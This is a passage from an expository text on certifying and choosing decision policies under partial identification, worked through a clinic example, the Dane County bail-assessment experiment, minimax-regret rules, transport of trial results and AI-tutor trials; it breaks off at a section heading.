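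A different kind of restriction can give a single answer instead of a range. Suppose the written rule gives same-day visits to older callers from 38.0°C and to younger ones from 39.0°C. At 39.0°C, where both groups get same-day visits, 82% of younger callers and 70% of older ones recover, a gap of 12 points. At 38.5°C, only the older callers get same-day visits, and 73% of them recover. If effects are additive, meaning that the gap between the age groups is the same at every temperature, 85% of younger callers at 38.5°C would recover after a same-day visit. If the gap can vary freely with temperature, the records put no limits on that rate.

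A looser restriction is more likely to allow the true model, but it also allows more models in which changing the rule does harm, so the method keeps the existing rule more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend considering only limited changes to the rule, because these require less extrapolation.

### The Dane County experiment

The team applied the method to its own experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for bail decisions. The assessment scores an arrestee from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of committing a new crime, and it flags people at high risk of committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these results into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the arrestee without a deposit.

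The data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases before a single judge, who saw the assessment in 948 cases chosen at random. The experiment did not randomize any component of the assessment, so arrestees with the same risk factors always got the same scores. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of giving the judge the existing assessment, but the researchers had to extrapolate to predict the effect of a different flag or recommendation. With a control group, they could make assumptions about the effect of showing the assessment rather than about the crime rate. Effects often vary less than crime rates do from one kind of person to another.

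The researchers first considered changing the threshold for the violence flag. Arrestees get 0 to 6 risk points, and those with 4 or more are flagged. The researchers estimated the effect of showing the assessment at each number of points. The largest jump between neighbouring estimates was 1.6 percentage points among unflagged arrestees and 43.3 among flagged ones. They then assumed that the true effect could change by at most C times this jump per risk point, and tried values of C from 1 to 10.

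With C = 3, the effect without a flag can change by only 4.8 percentage points per risk point, but the effect with a flag can change by more than 100. The data are therefore informative about removing flags but provide almost no information about adding them.

The result also depends on how bad a new violent offence is compared with an unnecessary flag. If an offence is u times as bad as a flag, removing flags is worthwhile when they prevent fewer than one offence per u people flagged. When an offence was treated as up to 7 times as bad as a flag, the method raised the threshold to at least 6 points, even with C = 10, which would reduce the number of people flagged by 95%. With C = 3, the method returned to the existing threshold of 4 once an offence was treated as 13 times as bad as a flag.

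The judge's behaviour helps explain the lenient result. Among arrestees with more than 4 risk points, showing the judge the assessment increased the rate of cash bail decisions by over 30 percentage points. But for those with 5 points, there was no matching fall in violent offences.

Ben-Michael and colleagues leave policy-makers and the affected communities to decide how to weigh the harms. They cite a survey in which half of respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between 5 days and 6 months in detention. If a flag were as serious as a month in detention, an assault would be between one sixth and six times as serious as a flag, which is within the range that supports a higher threshold. But a flag is usually less serious than a month in detention, so the right ratio could be higher. The analysis also used 80% confidence intervals, so the evidence for the change is weaker than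 a conventional 95% certificate requires.

A second analysis kept the threshold at 4 and changed the weights of seven risk factors, assuming that their effects were additive. When an offence was treated as being as bad as a flag, the best worst-case policy flagged nobody. When an offence was treated as somewhat worse, the policy gave less weight to earlier violent convictions and to a violent current charge. Once an offence was treated as 14 times as bad as a flag, the method kept the original weights. When the researchers allowed pairs of risk factors to interact, the method kept the existing rule. They also found some statistical evidence of such interactions, so the case for changing the weights is weak.

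### Why the release recommendation stayed the same

The researchers studied the choice between cash bail and a signature bond using the 1,544 cases in which the recommendation depended on the scores for missed court dates and new crimes. The existing rule recommends cash bail if either score is 5 or 6. The data include no arrestee with a 5 or 6 on either score who was recommended for a signature bond, and no arrestee with very low scores who was recommended for cash bail.

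Even if the effects of the two scores are additive, the data identify the effect of recommending cash bail only for people with a court-date score of 2 to 4 and a crime score of 3 or 4. Only three people with a crime score of 3 received a cash bail recommendation, so the estimates are very imprecise. The method kept the existing rule unless the researchers gave little weight to violent offences and required little confidence.

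The two six-level risk scores also did not change. To identify the additive model, the researchers would have needed to see all six levels of a score for each value of every risk factor. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of strong evidence for changing the existing rule does not show that the rule is desirable.

### When the algorithm only advises

In Dane County the assessment is only advice to the judge, so the effect of a flag depends on how the judge responds to it. The analysis averages over these responses, which is reasonable if judges would respond to flags under the new rule as they did before. They might not if 95% of the flags disappeared, because a judge could take a rare flag more seriously.

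The analysis also assigns a cost to the flag instead of to the cash bail that may follow it. A policy-maker probably cares more about the bail. Including the cost of the judge's decisions made the results too uncertain to support any change.

The clinic would face the same problem if nurses could decline the learned policy's advice. Suppose the policy would raise overall recovery by 3 percentage points if nurses always followed it, but they follow it for only 40% of disputed callers. If those callers are typical, the gain is 1.2 points. It could be zero if nurses accept the advice only where it makes no difference, or more than 3 points if they reject it only where it would do harm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier large pilot that randomized caseworkers' access to a tool recommending employment programmes,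 but the caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

An organisation can measure the effect of advice by randomizing who sees it. The clinic could show nurses the learned policy's advice on a random half of calls and compare recovery rates. This comparison would certify or reject a gain from the advice without extrapolation. For bail, comparing rearrest rates is not enough, since a judge could reduce rearrests by imposing cash bail on everyone.

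Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore count two kinds of error: releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Nobody observes the second error directly. But randomization makes the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released the same with and without the score, apart from chance. If the judge correctly releases 62% of arrestees with the score and 60% without it, needless bail must be 2 percentage points lower with the score. This assumes that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision.

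### How the score changed the judge's decisions

*Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai 2026) summarizes how often the judge and the score agreed in the same 1,891 cases.

| Judge's decision and score's recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge releases, score recommends bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
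| Judge imposes bail, score recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the judge the score increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, but did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error. The data are therefore not enough to certify that the advice helps, though they do not rule out a small benefit or harm.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when the judge should see the score. The best rule they found shows it only for arrestees with a violence flag and fairly high scores for the other two risks. They estimate that this would lower the error rate by just 1 percentage point compared with never showing the score.

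### Could the score replace the judge?

No group in the experiment had its bail decisions made by the score alone, but cases where the judge and the score disagreed allow a partial comparison. The records show whether police rearrested the people the judge released against the score's recommendation. But when the judge imposed bail and the score recommended release, nobody knows what would have happened if the judge had followed the score.

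Suppose that 30% of the people whom the judge released against the score's recommendation were arrested again. Following the score would then have imposed needless bail on the other 70%, who make up 14.5% of all arrestees, and avoided a mistaken release for 6.2% of all arrestees. For the 9.4% on whom the judge imposed bail against the score's recommendation, following the score would either have avoided needless bail or caused a mistaken release. Needless bail would therefore have risen by at least 5.1 percentage points, but the overall error rate could have changed by anything from −1.1 to +17.7 points.

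This range is 18.8 points wide, twice the 9.4% of cases with an unknown outcome. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that using outcomes from both groups of a randomized trial can narrow it. Here, when the judge saw the score, they imposed bail against it in only 7.4% of cases, so the range narrows to about 14.8 points or less.

In the actual data, following the score alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's own decisions. The difference in mistaken releases was generally not statistically significant. The judge alone is clearly preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios the results are inconclusive, so a policy-maker who thinks a new crime is worse than needless bail cannot conclude that the judge does better. A preprint of *Does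 AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported clearer results for missed court dates and new violent crimes, where the score alone had a significantly higher overall error rate.

These bounds can exclude zero because the error count depends only on what would happen after release. Bounds on the welfare gain from records alone always include zero. However, fewer errors do not guarantee higher welfare. Imposing cash bail on someone who would be rearrested after release counts as correct even if cash bail does nothing to prevent crime. The results come from one judge and about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

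The same method can evaluate any algorithm whose decisions researchers can compute from the case files. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 the risk factors behind the score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge, overall and in every subgroup. But the judge may have had information that Llama 3 lacked, such as a police officer's account of the arrest and what the defence lawyer said about the arrestee's job and family. Llama 3 is also much weaker than current models. Researchers could test a newer model on the same cases without letting it decide anyone's bail. The bounds would show whether it or the judge made better decisions only if their decisions differed enough in cases with known outcomes.

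## What should be decided when the data cannot show which policy is better?

When the bounds on a gain include zero, the data cannot certify the new policy, but the clinic still has to choose a visit for every disputed caller. If nothing limits hidden confounding, its records of past overrides show only that the gain among these callers is between −0.455 and +0.245. If the clinic must handle them all alike, it would keep its current practice under minimax regret, because the largest possible regret is 0.245 from keeping it and 0.455 from adopting the learned policy. It can reduce its largest possible regret further by using the learned policy for only some of these callers.

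Write L for the lower end of the interval, which is negative here, and U for the upper end. Suppose the clinic applies the learned policy to a random share a of the disputed callers. If the gain is U, the clinic misses (1 − a) × U. If the gain is L, it loses a × (−L). A larger share reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − a) × U = a × (−L), which gives a = U/(U − L).

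The largest regret is then U × (−L)/(U − L). For the clinic, the share is 0.245/0.700 = 35% and the largest regret is about 0.16.

Manski gives a more general formula for two policies whose welfare is uncertain. In an earlier example, recovery was between 55% and 85% under the new policy and between 50% and 75% under the old one. The new policy could be up to 35 percentage points better or up to 20 points worse, so the formula gives it a share of 35/(35 + 20) = 64%.

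The 35% share can leave callers worse off than current practice would. In the worst state, recovery falls by 0.35 × 0.455 = 16 percentage points among disputed callers, or 3.2 points over all callers. Manski therefore calls such choices reasonable rather than optimal. The clinic can defend its decision because every other share has a higher maximum regret, but it has no certificate. To keep the loss among disputed callers to at most 5 points, it would have to limit the share to 0.05/0.455 = 11%.

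### When the interval is itself an estimate

So far we have assumed that the clinic knows L and U exactly. In practice it estimates them, and sampling error changes which rules are optimal. Suppose the clinic estimates a gain of 10.5 points among disputed callers, with normally distributed error and a standard error σ of 1.5 points. Hidden confounding could bias the estimate by up to k = 12 points in either direction, so the estimated bounds are −1.5 and +22.5 points. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, examine which rules are optimal under three standard criteria in such problems.

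Admissibility is the weakest criterion. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under partial identification with normal errors, every rule is admissible, even "adopt only if the estimated gain is negative". Suppose one rule dominated another. Where the data cannot determine the sign of the gain, the dominating rule must adopt at least as often as the other if the gain is positive, and at most as often if it is negative. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the two rules must adopt equally often. With normal errors, two rules that adopt equally often over a range of such states must be the same rule, so neither dominates the other.

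Admissibility is more useful without partial identification. If the estimate is unbiased, any rule other than adopting the policy above some cut-off is dominated. The usefulness of admissibility also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If neither the error nor the bias can exceed 1 point, an estimate above 2 points proves that the gain is positive, so a rule that uses this information dominates tossing a coin regardless of the data.

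Maximin again keeps the status quo regardless of the data, because any chance of adopting a worse policy lowers welfare. The theorem assumes that the status quo's lowest possible welfare can occur in a state where the new policy is no better. This assumption holds if the clinic knows its current recovery rate, but fails in the example with ranges of 55–85% and 50–75%, where maximin selects the new policy.

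Decisions under minimax regret do depend on the data, but more than one rule may be optimal. Suppose the true bias is unknown and the estimate is centred on zero, so the gain could be k or −k. If a rule adopts the new policy with probability p, its regret is (1 − p) × k when the gain is k and p × k when the gain is −k. No rule can therefore have a maximum regret below k/2, which is 6 points here.

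Adopting whenever the estimate is positive has a regret of exactly k/2 at this point, but a higher one nearby. If the estimate is centred slightly below zero, the gain could still be almost k, and the clinic would miss it more than half the time. This raises the maximum regret above k/2 whenever k exceeds σ√(π/2), or about 1.25 standard errors. In the example it reaches 9.1 points. To keep it at 6, the chance of adoption must rise gradually with the estimate, so the clinic has to randomize for some estimates. (This conclusion covers rules under which a higher estimate never makes adoption less likely.)

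Many gradual rules achieve the minimum. Jörg Stoye solved this one-estimate problem in 2012 with a smooth curve that always leaves some chance of either choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues add a straight ramp, on which the share rises from 0 at an estimate of −k* to 1 at k*, where

k* = k × [1 − 2Φ(−k*/σ)]

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Any weighted average of the two rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many. In the example, k* is almost exactly 12 points. The ramp gives the learned policy to (10.5 + 12)/24 = 94% of disputed callers, while the smooth curve gives it to 87%.

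The ramp randomizes over the narrowest range of estimates among symmetric rules of this general shape. It also matches U/(U − L) when sampling error is small. The ramp and the smooth curve both have a maximum regret of 6 points, which occurs when the estimate is centred on zero, so minimax regret does not favour either. But when the estimate is centred on 10.5 points, the worst average regret is about 1.5 points with the ramp and 3.1 with the smooth curve. That seems a good reason to prefer the ramp.

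### How much confounding can the decision tolerate?

If k is below 1.25 standard errors, the unique minimax-regret rule is to adopt whenever the estimate is positive, as if there were no bias. The clinic does not need to randomize, because sampling error alone makes the chance of adoption rise slowly enough.

Montiel Olea and colleagues use this result to ask how strong confounding could be before the clinic should hedge. Suppose the estimated gain is 3 points with a standard error of 3. The usual breakdown point is 3 points, because a larger bias could reverse the sign of the estimate. Under minimax regret, the clinic should adopt the policy fully until the possible bias exceeds 3/[1 − 2Φ(−1)] = 4.4 points. If the estimate were half a point with the same standard error, full adoption would still be the choice for a possible bias of up to 3.8 points.

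This standard is much less demanding than certification. With an estimate of 3 points and a standard error of 3, the one-sided 95% lower bound is −1.9 points before allowing for any bias. A clinic should not cite the higher breakdown point as evidence that its policy is safe.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023, first circulated in 2021) extends Stoye's solution from one estimate to many. The unknown can be a whole curve, such as enrolment at every level of village need, and the optimal rule still depends on a single weighted sum of the data. Yata applies it to a programme in Burkina Faso that scored 293 villages and built schools in the highest-ranked ones. Over a plausible range of limits on how fast enrolment can change with the score, the optimal decision is not to build schools in the top 20% of the remaining villages.

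Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, consider raising the minimum ability score for a Colombian college subsidy. The data show the subsidy's effect only at the eligibility cut-offs. Extrapolating from there, they estimate a net loss of about $6,350 per student excluded, and under most of the assumptions they try, the rule keeps the current cut-off. With the largest increase and the loosest limit on how the effect can vary, the estimate could be off by up to $12,237, and the rule raises the cut-off with 24% probability.

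These exact solutions treat errors as normal with a known variance. For large samples more generally, Kido (2023) shows in *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* that inserting estimated bounds into U/(U − L) is not generally optimal, because bounds often involve a maximum or minimum of several estimates. His rule adjusts the estimates before using them. In *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) offer a different approximation, in which sampling error and the width of the interval shrink together. Researchers have not yet settled on one large-sample theory.

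### Bayesian and cautious alternatives

A Bayesian clinic would put a probability distribution on q, the recovery rate that the learned policy's visit would have produced among the 70% of callers who did not get it. In the records without a confounding cap, the policy's gain is 0.70 × (q − 0.65). If the clinic treats every value of q as equally likely, the mean is 0.50 and it keeps current practice. Among callers who did get that visit, 80% recovered, so the clinic might instead expect q to be about 0.75 and adopt the policy for everyone, with an expected gain of 7 points. The clinic cannot find out which belief is right by collecting more records of the same kind.

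The Bayesian approach still has an advantage, because it can give little weight to implausible states. The 35% share depends on the extreme states in which all or none of the 70% would have recovered, and few clinicians would find either plausible. If the clinic has solid knowledge about hidden confounding but cannot express it as a firm limit, it can make better use of that knowledge with a probability distribution.

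A robust Bayesian uses a distribution only for what the data can reveal and considers every possibility for the rest. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal choice can then depend on whether the clinic evaluates regret before or after seeing the data, which never happens with a single prior. Suppose the bias is at most 12 points, the standard error is 3, and the estimate is centred on either +3 or −3 points with equal probability. After a positive estimate, a clinic that evaluates regret at that point gives the learned policy to 62.5% of disputed callers. A clinic that chose its rule in advance could optimally give it to 68%, to make up for the 16% of samples in which the estimate has the wrong sign.

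Averaging squared regret leads to partial adoption with or without bias. In *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* by Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), the optimal adoption share is always strictly between 0 and 1, even for a narrow interval. The share is 92% when the estimate is one standard error above zero and there is no bias, and it moves towards 50% as the possible bias grows.

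A clinic may choose maximin deliberately because it believes that it owes callers at least the care they get now, and that harm from a new policy is worse than a missed improvement. It is then consistent to keep the status quo until the evidence rules out harm, and applying maximin to a confidence set allows the clinic to adopt the new policy once that happens. The main drawback is that a clinic that never tries the new policy may never get such evidence. Manski's *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* raises this objection to institutions that privilege existing policy.

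### Objections to minimax regret

Chernoff's objection, that an option nobody picks can change the choice between the others, also applies to shares. Suppose the clinic also considers applying its written rule without overrides, which could give a recovery rate among disputed callers anywhere from 45.5% to 75.5%. Minimax regret assigns nobody to this option, yet the learned policy's share falls from 35% to 26%. The share falls because the learned policy could now fall further short of the best alternative, which could reach 75.5% instead of the 69.5% possible under current practice.

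Manski's reply that minimax regret need never lead to a dominated option offers little reassurance here, because with partial identification and normal errors, no rule for choosing between two policies is dominated. A clinic can at least fix its list of options before it sees the results and explain why each one is a serious candidate.

The answer also depends on which states the clinic considers possible. The table below applies the formula to the clinic's records under different limits on how much hidden factors changed the odds of getting the learned policy's visit.

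| Cap | Range of the gain among disputed callers | Learned policy's share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0 to 0.165 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | −0.035 to 0.175 | 83% | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.175 to 0.198 | 53% | 0.09 |
| None | −0.455 to 0.245 | 35% | 0.16 |

Without a cap, the share is 1 − 0.65, where 65% is the recovery rate after the written rule's visit. The 80% recovery rate after the learned policy's visit does not affect the share, because the callers it describes would get that visit either way. Manski answers that the list of states must be credible, and that researchers should derive it from data and well-supported assumptions. This is sound advice, but the clinic's records still cannot determine the cap, which was also the problem in trying to certify a gain. A Bayesian has to defend a prior instead of a cap.

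Another objection to partial adoption is that it treats like cases differently. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a fatal disease with two treatments, only one of which works, and nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole community or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the community saves exactly half. He thinks people could reasonably argue for either choice.

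Randomization gives every disputed caller the same chance of each visit, which answers part of the objection, but it does not help someone who was harmed and learns that a similar caller got the better visit. Treating everyone alike raises the clinic's largest regret from 0.16 to 0.245. Banning explicit randomization would not ensure equal treatment, because a rule could use an irrelevant detail, such as the last digit of a phone number, in place of a coin. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider such rules unnatural and recommend the ramp to planners who want to randomize as little as possible.

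### Partial adoption as a source of evidence

If the clinic chooses the callers at random, partial adoption also produces the evidence that the records lacked. Suppose the disease in Manski's example arrives in two waves. Doctors who split the first wave between the two treatments learn which one works and can save everyone in the second.

Suppose the clinic has 2,000 disputed callers a year and uses the learned policy for 700 of them, chosen at random. If 72% of these recover, compared with 69.5% of the other 1,300, the estimated gain is 2.5 points with a standard error of 2.1. The two-sided 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +6.7 points. This is much narrower than the 70-point range the records allowed, but it includes zero, so the clinic still cannot certify a gain. If the clinic plans a single analysis after four years and the rates stay the same, the standard error falls to 1.06 points and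 the one-sided lower bound rises to +0.8. If staff picked the 700 callers instead, hidden confounding could again bias the comparison.

Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposes updating the share for each new cohort as evidence accumulates. Regulators could allow limited sales of a new drug while long-term trials continue, permit wider use as the evidence improves, and eventually make a final decision. A clinic that does this should compare callers within each cohort before combining the results. Otherwise, a mild winter that coincided with a larger share would make the learned policy look better than it is.

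The share that minimizes regret for current callers may not be the best one for learning. Using the learned policy for only 10% of disputed callers would limit the possible loss among them to 4.6 points, but it would raise the first year's standard error to about 3.4 points. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, Manski (2008) also makes an exception when large fixed costs make it too expensive to run two policies side by side.

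### Limiting the total loss while learning

Online learning algorithms adjust their choices after every case, and some limit how far their total loss can exceed that of a trusted baseline. In each round, the algorithm divides its weight among several policies and then observes their losses. Regret here means the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Standard methods keep regret on the order of √(T ln A) over T rounds with A policies, even if an adversary chooses the losses. But the amount by which their total loss exceeds the baseline's can also grow with √T.

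*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that limits excess loss over the baseline to the order of (ln T)². It starts close to the baseline and shifts weight away as evidence for another policy accumulates. Apart from logarithmic factors, it also keeps the usual worst-case guarantee and learns faster when losses come from a stable distribution. Earlier methods achieved only some of these guarantees at once. The guarantees require that losses react only to a limited degree to the algorithm's past choices.

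The benefit appears only over long periods. Ignoring constants, which could be large, (ln T)² is about 85 after T = 10,000 rounds, while √(T ln 2), the standard rate for two policies, is about 83. After a million rounds, they are about 191 and 833. The guarantee limits the total excess loss, but the algorithm may still fail to beat the baseline.

COMPASS-Hedge also requires knowing what every policy would have lost in each round. An investor can look up the returns on shares she did not buy, but the clinic never sees how a caller would have recovered after the other visit. Related work by Müller and colleagues requires only the outcome of the action taken, but it assumes that the baseline chooses every option with positive probability, which is not true of a clinic that always follows its written rule.

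## Does a certificate carry over to a new population or environment?

Every certificate so far covers only the population that supplied the data, or one just like it. Suppose a randomized trial at one clinic finds that the learned policy raises the recovery rate by 3 percentage points, and a clinic in another town wants to adopt the policy without running its own trial. Statisticians use the term transport for applying a conclusion about the population studied to a different one. Randomization does not justify transport, because it makes the trial's two groups comparable with each other but not with people elsewhere.

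The second clinic has to assume a limit on how fast the gain changes with circumstances. Suppose the towns differ mainly in their callers' average age, by ten years. If the gain changes by at most 1 point for every five years of age, it is between 1 and 5 points in the second town (0.01 to 0.05), so the policy is an improvement there. If the gain can change by 2 points for every five years, it could be between −1 and 7 points, and the second clinic can't use the trial to certify the policy.

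These ranges ignore sampling error. When the first clinic analyzed only the disputed callers, the standard error was 0.65 points and the lower bound on the gain was 1.9 points. Subtracting 2 points for transport gives −0.1, so the second clinic cannot certify the policy even at the slower rate. If a trial four times as large gave the same estimate, the bound would rise to +0.5. At 2 points per unit, the allowance for transport is 4 points. This exceeds the estimated gain, so no increase in trial size would be enough.

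A trial in a more similar town gives a tighter bound. Suppose a trial at a third clinic, one unit away from the second, measures a gain of 5 points. Even if the gain can change by 2 points per unit, the second clinic's gain is at least 3 points, again ignoring sampling error. Several trials can show that an assumed rate is too low but not that it is high enough for the next town, as with the assumed limit on how fast recovery changes with temperature.

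### Combining trials from several places

Ishihara and Kitagawa turn this assumption into a decision rule in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021, revised September 2026). They start from Manski's complaint that standard meta-analysis describes a population of studies rather than the population of patients a clinician has to treat. Their planner has estimates from several places but none from the target. The effects in any two places can differ by at most C times the distance between them, where distance can combine many recorded characteristics. The planner adopts the policy if a weighted average of the estimates, net of costs, is positive.

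Each choice of weights gives a combined estimate with a standard error s and a largest possible bias b. The maximum regret of the rule is

s × η(b/s), where η(a) is the largest value of t × Φ(a − t) for t ≥ 0

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the second clinic, with only the first clinic's trial and a limit of 1 point per unit, s is 0.65 and b is 2, so the maximum regret is about 1.2 points. If the gain were sure to be the same in both towns, it would be 0.11 points. (Randomizing the decision, as minimax regret can require under partial identification, would lower the 1.2 to 1.)

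With several studies, the planner weights them to minimize worst-case regret. The weights balance bias, which is smaller for studies in similar places, against sampling error, which is smaller for large studies. Minimizing worst-case regret puts more emphasis on avoiding bias than minimizing worst-case mean squared error does, so it tends to favour studies from similar places.

Ishihara and Kitagawa apply the rule to 14 estimates from randomized trials of job training in eight countries. They ask whether to offer training to women aged 25 and over in Japan, the UK and Peru, for which they have no such estimate. Distance depends on sex, age group, OECD membership, economic growth and unemployment. If training costs $1,500 and a year's salary is about $30,000, the training has to raise employment by 5 percentage points to pay for itself within a year. The table gives the combined estimate of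 the effect on employment, in percentage points, for three ways of choosing the weights.

| Target | Minimax regret | Minimax mean square error | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| UK | 7.8 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Peru | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

With a threshold of 5 points, minimax regret favours training in Japan and the UK, mean square error favours it only in the UK, and the Bayesian rule favours it nowhere. The results for Japan differ largely because minimax regret gives more than 60% of the weight to the US trial, the closest one, while mean square error gives it about 30%.

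None of these recommendations is a certificate. The US trial estimated an effect of 7.1 points with a standard error of 4.6, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is −0.5 points even for the Americans in the trial. That bound does not yet account for the cost of training or for differences between the US and Japan.

The results in the table use C = 0.025, which Ishihara and Kitagawa chose by leaving out each estimate in turn and checking how well the others guided the decision. The others predicted the sign of the omitted estimate in 11 of 14 cases. Ishihara and Kitagawa acknowledge that this way of choosing C has no theoretical justification, and their data give some reason to doubt the value it produced. Under this value, the effects on men and women who are otherwise alike can differ by at most 2.5 points. In Argentina, the estimates were 24.5 points for men and 0.5 for women, a gap of 24 points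 with a standard error of about 8. In Colombia, the estimate was 8.6 points higher for women than for men. Chance could explain part of these gaps, especially as they are among the largest from many possible comparisons.

The recommendations are less sensitive to C than a certificate would be. With the 5-point threshold, they are the same at every value of C that Ishihara and Kitagawa tried from 0.02 upwards, but the range of effects consistent with the data widens as C increases. The method also doesn't correct for publication bias, so if journals mostly publish favourable trials, the planner will adopt too often.

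### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomized trials of AI tutors illustrate how much an AI system's effects can differ between settings. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, where teachers planned lessons in which pairs of students worked with the Gemini model. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave university students an assistant that drew on their course materials. Effects are in standard deviations (SD) of each trial's outcome.

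| Setting | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Mathematics test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 2 years | Mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| US university, one semester | Final grade, sections of the same course | −0.37 |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect in Sierra Leone is 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which gives a one-sided lower bound of about 0.06 SD. Another school system could rely on this trial only if its own effect were at most 0.06 SD smaller than the effect in Sierra Leone. The effect in Tennessee was about 0.2 SD smaller, and the university estimate was negative.

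In the Sierra Leone trial, the effect was larger for students with higher initial mathematics scores, rising by about 0.2 SD for each additional SD. If that relationship is linear, a class that starts a third of an SD below the trial's average would lose the entire 0.06 SD, even with the same teachers and lessons.

The settings also differed in how much students used the tutor. Classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini. In Tennessee, the median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two thirds of practice days, and the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. At the university, participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD, so the assistant may have replaced work that helped students learn.

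The measured gain also depends on the status quo. Students in the Tennessee control group often practised with other mathematics software, while those in Sierra Leone continued with standard lessons in a country where qualified teachers are scarce. Even a tutor that works equally well everywhere will produce a smaller gain in a school that already has good software.

These three trials do not isolate the effect of the setting, because the tutors and outcomes differed too. The policy can also change within a trial, as it did in Sierra Leone, where an update replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Limiting the conclusion to universities would not be enough either. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), classes that used AI in ways their instructors had designed gained 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised written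 exams. A school that wants to apply a result in a new setting would have to specify the tutor, how teachers use it and which lessons it replaces, and then justify a bound on the effect of every remaining difference.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Distributionally robust policy learning assumes a limit on the total change in the population instead of on the rate at which effects vary. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) describes the basic method. The analyst considers every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the one that produced the data, finds each policy's lowest welfare over this set, and picks the policy whose lowest welfare is highest. For a certificate of improvement, the clinic would instead find the lowest gain over the set.

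Suppose that half of the first clinic's disputed callers live alone, and that the learned policy does not use this information. In the trial, the policy raises recovery by 40 points among disputed callers who live with others and lowers it by 10 points among those who live alone. The average gain is 15 points among disputed callers, or 3 points among all callers. If a share q of disputed callers in the second town live alone, the average gain among disputed callers there is 40 − 50q points, which reaches zero at q = 80%.

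A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals q ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.5). With a radius of 0.05, the share living alone could rise to about 66%, and the gain would still be at least 7 points among disputed callers, or 1.4 points overall. The policy remains an improvement until the radius reaches 0.19.

If only household size differs, the second clinic can look up the share of callers living alone and does not need a worst case. With 60% living alone, the gain is 10 points among disputed callers, or 2 points overall. A radius is more useful when the future mix is unknown or when similar callers might respond differently in the new town. The clinic then has no direct measurement of the shift and must justify the radius as it would a limit on the rate of change.

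More data from the first clinic cannot show how large the radius should be. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) proves that, for a given radius, regret on the robust objective shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and faster when few people are near the point where the best action changes. These rates don't show whether the real shift will fall within that radius.

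*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) recommends matching the radius to the shift expected in use. Its simulations test treatment policies guided by PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, and measure outcomes in months. Under a shift of 0.25, a policy trained with that radius reached 46.6 months, compared with 39.1 for a policy trained with no allowance for shift. Under a shift of 1, larger than any radius used in training, a robust policy still outperformed the ordinary one, with 25.1 months compared with 17.5. But both results were much worse than those under the smaller shift, so a policy that is more robust than an alternative may still not perform acceptably.

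The abstaining policies of Sawarni and colleagues have a similar interpretation. In their model, a shift in outcomes of size α lowers worst-case welfare by α if the policy chooses one action, but by only α/2 if it tosses a coin. The robust policy therefore commits to an action only where that action's estimated advantage exceeds α. If outcomes may have shifted by 4 points since the clinic collected its records, an estimated 3-point benefit is too small to commit to the visit that the learned policy recommends.

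### Testing on more than one test set

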